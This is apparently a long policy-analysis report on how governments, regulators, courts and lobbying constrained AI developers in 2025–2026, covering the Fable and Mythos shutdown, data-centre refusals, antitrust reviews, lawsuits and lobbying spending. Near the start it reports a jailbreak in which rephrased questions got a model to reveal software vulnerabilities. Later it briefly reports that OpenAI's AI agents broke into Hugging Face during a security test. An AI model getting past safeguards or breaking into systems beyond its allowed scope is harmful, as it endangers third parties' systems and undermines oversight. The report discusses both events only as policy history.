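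*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a technique for getting past those safeguards, commonly called a jailbreak. The department's letter gave no details. It relied on export controls, and its ban on foreign nationals covered those living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it switched both models off for everyone because the ban was so broad. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

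The warning reportedly came from Amazon. According to media reports summarised by Roytburg, Amazon researchers tested Fable after its release and found that they could get it to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon then took the finding to the White House, although some reports say it told Anthropic first. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with about $8 billion invested and up to $25 billion more committed. It also competes with Anthropic by developing its own models and selling those of other companies.

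In economic theory, a company can harm a rival by giving evidence to regulators, and two analysts told Roytburg that Amazon might not mind seeing Anthropic suffer a setback. But Amazon would also have lost a great deal from a lasting ban, because its stake in Anthropic accounted for more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter and Anthropic buys computing capacity from it. Alarm is at least as plausible a motive as rivalry, and outsiders cannot determine Amazon's motive without its internal documents.

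It is also hard to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one situation. Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model built to write secure code can find such flaws. One of them, Chris Wysopal, added that shutting off the models hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use them to find flaws in their own software.

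Critics replied that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, then promoted Fable by stressing the safeguards that separated the two models. A way to bypass those safeguards was serious if they were essential, but Fable added little danger if competing models could do the same things without a jailbreak, as Anthropic claimed. The government did not publish the evidence needed to tell which was the case.

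The dispute with the Pentagon makes the security explanation harder to accept at face value. Two days after the order, Hegseth celebrated by posting that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order singled out Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The administration may therefore have turned to export controls because those requests had failed, a step it did not have to take with OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

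The order ended through negotiation, without a court ruling. In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, and to set up research teams to work on the government's security concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

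These terms could hurt Anthropic more than the 18 days did. If testing delayed each new model by two weeks and leads were as short as in autumn 2026, a model could lose most of its time as the leading model. The delays would help OpenAI and Google unless they submitted to similar tests, so Anthropic has a clear reason to want its promises to become the basis of industry-wide rules, as it said it hoped they would.

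### How much an 18-day shutdown might cost

Anthropic has not published what it lost in June. The rough calculation below illustrates the possible scale, assuming sales were running at $47 billion a year, close to four times the company's second-quarter revenue.

| Assumption | Calculation | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude sales stop for 18 days | $47 billion × 18 ÷ 365 | $2.3 billion |
| Fable and Mythos bring in a tenth of sales | $2.3 billion × 10% | $0.23 billion |
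| Rivals take 5% of sales for a year | $47 billion × 5% | $2.35 billion |

The top row is far too high an estimate of the actual loss, because most Claude models stayed available. The annual rate may be too low, though. If Blodget's estimate of $5.65 billion in June sales is right, 18 days of all sales would be worth $3.4 billion, and a tenth of that $0.34 billion.

Even the smaller figure could overstate the immediate loss, because some customers would have used Opus 4.8 instead, others would have put off work until July, and monthly subscribers had already paid. But a company that rents its computing capacity must keep paying for it during a shutdown, so any lost sales reduce profit by almost the same amount unless it can put the chips to other uses.

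The calculation also shows why customers who leave for good matter more than the shutdown itself. Losing 5% of sales for a year costs as much as losing every sale for 18 days. If Fable and Mythos brought in a tenth of sales, losing 0.5% of sales for a year would cost as much as the shutdown. Some customers who had never used either model may also have left, because the order showed that the government could switch off a Claude product overnight. Foreign companies had the most reason to worry. Roytburg reports that the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted they might drift towards suppliers in their own countries, although Linthicum noted that Europe had no strong alternative.

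### Refused and delayed data centres

Local governments also restrict AI developers by refusing land or permits for data centres. In one of the largest refusals, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, declined in September 2025 to rezone farmland for a data centre that would draw about 1.4 gigawatts of power. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled the following month. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

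A developer can also continue with a project after a city rejects it. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a development called Project Blue in August 2025. The developer then pursued it on the same land without making the land part of the city, with an agreement for 286 megawatts of electricity. In the same month, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents opposed a 440-acre project and its developer withdrew.

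Moratoriums that cover a whole country or power grid are harder to avoid. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and lifted the pause in 2022. In 2023, it allotted only about 80 megawatts to four operators. Much of the construction moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, so Singapore lost investment while companies still expanded in the region.

US totals for blocked or delayed data centres are imprecise. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion worth of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That is about 2.5 gigawatts if the sum includes chips and a gigawatt costs $40 billion, or nearly 10 if it covers only buildings and power equipment, at perhaps $10 billion a gigawatt. The count also combines cancelled projects with ones that opened late or may still open. Because developers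 often pursue several sites for one planned data centre, a refusal at one site may not reduce how much they eventually build.

Even a short delay can be expensive if it postpones the opening of a large site. A developer would lose about $2 billion in sales if a 1.4-gigawatt site opened a month late, assuming that a gigawatt of capacity rents for $10 billion a year and that the developer makes $1.70 in sales for each dollar it spends on computing, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic would have lost if all its sales had stopped for 18 days. The estimate also assumes that the developer has customers waiting and cannot find other capacity. But a month lost on permits early in a project may not matter, because the site might have waited just as long for chips or a grid connection.

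### Separating restrictions from other causes

Anthropic first passed OpenAI on Ramp's count of business customers in April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon's designation, and it still led in October, after the June order. The restrictions may still have narrowed its lead, but the ranking alone cannot show by how much.

Each case differs in how much else was going on.

| Restriction | Unaffected group for comparison | What else affected the outcome |
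|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Users in other European countries | People bypassed the block |
| Pentagon designation | Companies without government contracts | The injunction came within a month, and demand for Claude was surging |
| Fable and Mythos order | Other developers, and customers of older Claude models | Computing capacity was short, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit a model |
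| Data-centre refusals | Similar projects that received permits | Chips and power were scarce |

In June, the shortage of computing capacity probably reduced the damage to Anthropic, because it could use the chips that had run Fable and Mythos for its other models, and rivals short of chips could not take on many new customers. OpenAI, the most obvious beneficiary, also could not freely sell its new GPT-5.6 that summer because of the request to limit it to vetted partners.

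Comparing the two companies' growth does not show whether the order did Anthropic lasting harm. Both grew by roughly 50% in the third quarter, but the government had put pressure on both, and Anthropic had also cut its prices and annoyed some users with Fable's data-retention rules.

Even a sizeable loss would be hard to detect in the quarterly accounts. The $2.35 billion in the illustration comes to about $590 million a quarter when spread over four quarters. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about that much in the third quarter, and they account for only a small part of that quarter's slowdown.

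Data on individual customers would be more informative than Anthropic's total revenue. The company knows which customers used Fable before 12 June and could compare their later spending with that of similar customers who used only its older models. It could also use the staggered reopening in late June, when more than 100 organisations got Mythos back several days before Fable returned for everyone else. For the Pentagon designation, the best comparison is between military contractors and similar companies without military work, in the weeks between 27 February and the injunction. These comparisons would need care, because military contractors and the organisations chosen to get Mythos back early differ from other customers in many ways.

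All the restrictions on a leading developer's products described here ended or shrank within about a month, except for the Pentagon's own refusal to buy Claude. They therefore provide little evidence of how many customers would come back after a six-month shutdown, which is long enough for a business to rebuild its software around another company's model.

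## Antitrust reviews and lawsuits against AI developers

Antitrust reviews and lawsuits can cost an AI developer money, make it accept new terms or discourage it from attempting a deal. They seldom take a product off sale overnight, as a government order can, and they can run for years while the company keeps growing.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study companies without accusing them of anything. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In each partnership, a cloud provider had invested in an AI developer, and the developer had promised to buy computing services from its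 investor.

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any tied to the latest investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this circular spending, and it makes the investment less risky for the cloud provider. If a provider invests $4 billion, gets it all back as orders, and spends $2.5 billion fulfilling them, its stake in the developer has cost it $2.5 billion. One provider also noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

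The documents also showed that one investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and that one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one developer could not release a model on its own service before offering it on its investor's cloud.

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about what the findings implied. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the findings but dismissed the staff's discussion of possible harms as speculation from a quick study of three deals. Ferguson wanted the FTC to keep large technology companies from controlling AI developers, but feared that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". He became chair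 three days later. As of May 2026, the FTC had filed no complaint over the partnerships, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026).

During the study, in July 2024, Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, about seven months after getting it. Reuters reported that Microsoft did so to stave off antitrust scrutiny. The concession was small, because OpenAI said it would keep its main partners informed through regular meetings.

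### Why British merger law did not reach the partnerships

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further than the FTC by asking whether the partnerships were mergers. The CMA can review a deal only if it gives one company some control over another or increases its existing control. The three levels of control, from lowest to highest, are material influence (the ability to sway a company's strategy), de facto control (the ability to decide that strategy), and full legal control. The deal must also pass a size test, and the CMA normally has four months to act after the deal closes or becomes public.

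| Partnership | Control the CMA found | Why it could not review the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A high degree of material influence | No increase in control since 2019 |
| Google and Anthropic | No material influence | No control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Left undecided | Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million, and the companies' combined share of any UK market was under 25% |

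Microsoft came closest to a full investigation. The CMA began reviewing its partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped Altman return, but so did the staff's threat to resign.

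The CMA concluded, and Microsoft accepted, that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. The CMA had not investigated at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed. An investor can therefore gain influence over a developer that is too small to attract regulators' attention, and keep that influence when the developer becomes a leader.

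The partnership also changed during the review. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, but in January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead. The CMA closed the case six weeks later, citing OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft as a reason for finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA links the new terms to OpenAI's demand for computing power, so a shortage of chips is a better-documented cause of the change than the inquiry, although the inquiry gave Microsoft another reason to agree.

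OpenAI also changed its account. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The published decision does not identify the inputs. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their computing contract over the following months, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to stress its dependence.

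The CMA found Anthropic's partnerships easier to rule out. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a deal with non-voting shares, no board seat, and supply contracts that left Anthropic free to use other providers. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the deciding factor was Anthropic's small size in Britain, which is unlikely to decide a case in its favor again. Britain has since raised the sales threshold to £100 million, but at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would pass it with only about 0.2% of its sales in the UK.

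### How a deal stays outside merger control

A large company can get many of the benefits of owning an AI developer without buying it.

1. It buys non-voting shares, or lends money that later converts into them. It then has no votes with which to control the developer.
2. It sells the developer computing power under a long contract. The developer may come to depend on it, but a supply contract counts as control only if the dependence gives the supplier power over the developer's strategy.
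3. It adds smaller rights. Amazon can advise Anthropic on major business decisions, use its models in Amazon products, and hear of any takeover bid in time to make a counteroffer.
4. If it mainly wants people and technology, it hires the developer's leaders and licenses its models, leaving the company itself in place. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024.

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counted eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law, though the hiring and licensing deals are the most likely to be brought under it. The UK's CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger before clearing it, and Brazil ordered a review even though the deal was below its usual revenue threshold.

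Size thresholds can also exempt outright purchases of small companies from merger review. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa (2026) points out in *AI Antitrust* that Hugging Face's yearly revenue is only $150 million, while an EU merger review normally requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU sales. The EU reviewed Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai even though Run:ai was below the threshold, and Nvidia challenged the EU's power to do so. A ruling is due in December 2026.

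In Britain, Google and Apple must now report deals above fairly low thresholds and wait before completing them, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *UK competition update 2025 in review and outlook for 2026*. The CMA would therefore learn early if Google planned to buy a large stake in another AI developer, while OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same purchase under the ordinary system, in which reporting is voluntary.

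### The argument that these deals are efficient

Barnett, who sees the partnerships as a division of labour, also disputes the fear that cloud providers will use them to take over AI. He draws on an older criticism of antitrust law. Suppose a business will pay $100 a month for cloud services and an AI model together, and can buy a model elsewhere for $20, which is what a model costs to supply. A cloud monopolist can already charge $80 for its cloud alone. If it forces customers to take its own model in a $100 bundle, it spends $20 supplying the model and keeps the same $80.

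Barnett accepts that, as an exception, bundling can be profitable if it forces an equally efficient competitor to enter two markets at once, as Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows did to Netscape. The calculation covers only one month, so it leaves out the possibility that a monopolist would give up profit now to stop a developer from becoming a threat later.

Jing, a former FTC staff member who worked on the partnerships study, argues that tying investment to cloud spending shuts out smaller providers such as CoreWeave, which cannot afford to invest billions in a customer. But OpenAI signed contracts with CoreWeave and Google in 2025, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal that October. These changes made OpenAI less dependent on one supplier, though no regulator had ordered them.

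Jing's concern about suppliers that are also competitors is harder to answer. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, agreed in 2026 to supply Anthropic with $45 billion of computing. SpaceX could learn when Anthropic plans to train a model, or raise prices at a critical moment. It might also compete less aggressively against a customer that large. Jing presents these as risks and gives no evidence that SpaceX has done any of them.

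Blocking the partnerships might not have produced more competition. The law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy suggests in Bloomberg Government that Microsoft would have put the money into its own models. Amazon similarly presents its investment as a way to "spur entry and competition" in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Amazon has an obvious interest in that view, but the partnerships supplied scarce computing power, so the limits of merger law probably helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow.

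### Competition cases that help OpenAI

Most of the competition cases open in late 2026 concern companies larger than OpenAI or Anthropic. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots for free while it investigates, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Vaithyanathan reports that the Commission considered Meta's access fee equivalent to a ban, and that Brazil and Türkiye also acted against Meta. OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that more than 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, stands to gain from these actions.

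The Commission is also examining whether Google uses publishers' and YouTube creators' material for AI without fair payment while denying competitors the same access. In the United States, the Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, and the FTC is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm.

OpenAI has encouraged scrutiny of its larger rivals. On 24 September 2025, it met the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, and described its "difficulties" in competing with established technology companies. It asked the EU to stop large platforms from locking in customers, and argued that AI developers need access to important data. OpenAI's main targets were Google, Apple and its largest investor, Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns EU Regulators of Big Tech’s Growing Grip on AI Markets* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI did not file a formal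 complaint.

In the meeting, OpenAI was using regulators to compete, although its complaint may be well founded. OpenAI sells ChatGPT through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and both companies can promote other assistants on them. It is hard to tell whether the meeting achieved anything. That December, the Commission opened its case over Google's use of content, but publishers had also been complaining about Google.

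Jing writes that OpenAI also threatened antitrust action over cloud-spending terms it found too restrictive. Even without a lawsuit, the threat may have strengthened OpenAI's position in negotiations.

Chatbot subscribers are suing four leading AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. In September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC would soon demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which tests AI models. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links the investigation to fears that AI could endanger people, so the investigation does not appear to be mainly about competition. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were also likely to face EU investigations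 after incidents that came to light over the summer.

### OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general changed OpenAI more than any competition authority did. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and US states supervise how charities use their assets, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could both have sued to block its restructuring.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, a decision it attributed partly to discussions with the two attorneys general. They let the restructuring go ahead that October. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety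 committee can halt the release of a model. Microsoft received about 27%.

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed to finish restructuring quickly. Under terms the Japanese investor SoftBank published in 2025, a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Others, including former employees and Elon Musk, also opposed the first plan, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit for changing it. The final structure removed limits on investors' profits and made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. In return, OpenAI accepted a committee's check on its releases that its competitors do not have, though it matters only if the committee is willing to use it.

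Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued to undo more of the change, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, a jury found for OpenAI because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his complaint was justified. Krishnamurthy notes that Musk would benefit if OpenAI stayed a small nonprofit, so the suit may be another case of competition through the courts.

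### New state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits over similar harms. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

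California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The state argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Both suits are too recent to have produced a judgment. OpenAI's revenue was flat when they were filed, but competitors released strong new models in the same weeks, so the flat revenue is weak evidence that the suits hurt sales. A court order could affect OpenAI more than damages would, particularly if a judge required strict age checks for ChatGPT alone and some users moved to Gemini or Meta's assistant.

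### Anthropic's payment to authors

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known payment in these disputes, to settle a private copyright suit by book authors. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies.

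Anthropic risked losing far more at trial. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, or up to $75 billion for 500,000 books. That was about 15 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time.

| Anthropic's sales rate | Days of sales needed to cover $1.5 billion |
|---|---|
| August 2025, about $5 billion a year | 110 |
| Third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year | 8 |

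The payment was therefore a serious expense for Anthropic when it agreed to it, but a minor one a year later. It would have put a start-up with $50 million in sales out of business.

The settlement changed Anthropic's conduct less than its size suggests. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it had already begun buying and scanning printed books. It could keep training on books it obtained legally, though the settlement did not give it permission for future copying.

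### Deals that nobody attempted

Lawsuits and reviews leave a record of payments and new terms, but there is no list of deals that companies abandoned before announcing them. Vaithyanathan reports that advisers increasingly treat a deal's structure as the main way to manage merger-review risk. This suggests that merger law affects AI companies even when authorities take no action, since some of the minority stakes might otherwise have been full acquisitions.

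FTC staff found documents in which companies considered whether a cloud provider might buy its AI partner outright. None of the three providers did so. Antitrust law may have deterred them, but the price or OpenAI's nonprofit control may have too. If the law did stop a purchase, it may have helped OpenAI or Anthropic by keeping it an independent competitor.

The CMA found one deal that was abandoned, but not because of a regulator. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never went ahead. The CMA pieced this together from a Microsoft internal document and OpenAI's answers to its questions. Comparing companies' internal documents from before and after a change in merger rules would be the best way to find out how many deals they drop because they expect a review.

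## What the companies ask governments for

AI companies make requests of governments through lobbyists, written comments and public essays. Lobbying leaves the most regular record because US law requires a company that lobbies federal officials to file quarterly reports. The company must report roughly how much it spent, which issues and bills it discussed, who lobbied for it, and whether they contacted Congress or particular agencies. It does not have to report which officials its lobbyists met or what they asked for.

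Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 listed the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The bill would make US chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones, which would help a company that is short of chips and could reduce Nvidia's foreign sales. Companies have to report that they lobbied on a bill but not which side they took, so the report alone does not show whether Anthropic supported it.

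Companies do not have to divide their spending by issue, and they can buy a good deal of political advice without reporting it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with a Washington firm on its AI messaging. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose its fees.

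For similar reasons, the often-quoted total of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 could be too high or too low. Bloomberg Government added up what outside lobbying firms earned from clients on AI issues, which leaves out spending on companies' own lobbyists. It also counted the whole fee when a report mentioned AI alongside other subjects, and its search terms included "big data" and "autonomous car".

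### How much they spend

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash means the published sources gave no figure. Meta's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is its annual total minus the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 8.0 | – | – |
| April–June 2025 | 0.92 | about 0.6 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
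| July–September 2025 | 1.0 | – | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.1 | – | about 6.7 | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2026 | – | – | 5.9 | – | – |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, but doesn't break that quarter's total down by company. The total was 23% higher than in the previous quarter and 61% higher than a year earlier. The 23% increase implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the separate figures for that quarter in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million.

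Other counts differ too. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025. For early 2026, *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), from the campaign group Tech Oversight, gives $4.1 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, while Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google. Some analysts may include more affiliated companies. Others may count outside firms' fees twice by adding the firms' reported income to the client's own report, which already includes it. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, and it is steeply upward for Anthropic and OpenAI.

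Anthropic and OpenAI still spend very little on lobbying relative to their revenue. Lobbying fell as a share of Anthropic's revenue, from 0.034% in the first quarter of 2026 to 0.017% in the second, because revenue grew faster than lobbying spending. OpenAI's share was probably about 0.018%, assuming revenue of $6.7 billion, an estimate based on its later growth.

Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That was about 0.013% of its roughly $200 billion in sales. Alphabet's $13.1 million and Nvidia's $4.9 million were each around 0.003% of sales or less. These shares are so small that none of the three companies is likely to be losing arguments in Washington because it can't afford lobbyists.

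### What they lobby about

The issues listed in Anthropic's lobbying reports closely follow its disputes with the government. In early 2026, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over Claude, it listed defence procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In the next quarter it listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable and Mythos in that quarter.

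Anthropic's record lobbying did not prevent the order, though it may have helped to end it within 18 days. The order and the Pentagon dispute also gave the company a reason to lobby more, so comparing lobbying with government actions could make it look as if the lobbying caused those actions. The order and the dispute do not explain the whole increase, since Anthropic's spending had already more than doubled in the spring of 2025, before the dispute began.

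OpenAI's lobbying reports list copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and privacy. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects that have little to do with leading AI models. Google's included online advertising and piracy, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), and Meta's in mid-2026 included children's safety online and energy. So although Meta's lobbying budget is much larger than Anthropic's, it may not lobby more about AI.

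The developers have well-funded opponents on copyright. The Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, and the songwriters' group ASCAP spent more on registered lobbyists than Anthropic did, by Bloomberg Government's count.

### Studies of company influence

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies might capture US regulation. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The study did not measure how often companies succeeded, and it had no comparison group of policies that companies tried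 and failed to influence.

In 2025, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued that companies can use safety and privacy techniques to avoid regulation. For example, a company might argue that encrypted or artificially generated data falls outside a privacy law, or offer its own model tests in place of a government standard. Their legal analysis shows how this could work, but not how often regulators accept such arguments. A company's voluntary test may also be a sensible starting point for a public standard when the government has no test of its own.

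*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a different idea, known as information capture, that regulated companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. US agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI, used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

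| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, most of them websites. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, and 38 commenters from several kinds of organisation made more than half of the self-citations.

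This is good evidence that companies do not dominate the research cited in public comments, but weaker evidence about the leading AI developers, because the business category covers all kinds of companies and a developer can describe its own unpublished data without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave detailed legal arguments to them.

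Companies may have most of their influence outside public comments. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They also point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, which their study did not measure.

### From licences to a slower pace

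In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. He also said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or freely available models.

OpenAI later moved away from that position. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from differing state laws and to preserve their ability to train on copyrighted material. Google made similar requests that month. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Competition from China and a president hostile to AI regulation may have changed his mind, but the reversal also shows that a company risks little by calling for a law Congress is unlikely to pass.

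The next detailed proposals came in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint from a leading developer. The developer was apparently OpenAI, since the blueprint came out the week Altman visited congressional leaders. The blueprint would turn the main requirements of California, New York and Illinois measures on advanced AI into federal law, then bar states from adding their own. It would also strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models.

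Anthropic wanted more federal power over releases and less preemption of state law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for published test results, regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The company wanted federal law to override state law only on the safety functions the federal law covered, so states could still regulate matters such as child safety. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei as writing that the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's objection to the Commerce Department's order two days later was consistent with this request, because the company objected to the lack of a clear standard and a fair process.

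A confidential draft of an Anthropic bill, leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that, in effect, only the Commerce Department could stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

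By then, Amodei had also begun to call for slower development. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was speeding up its own development and that safety work could no longer keep up. He cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China.

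In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law for the leading developers, with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies' safety work.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'.
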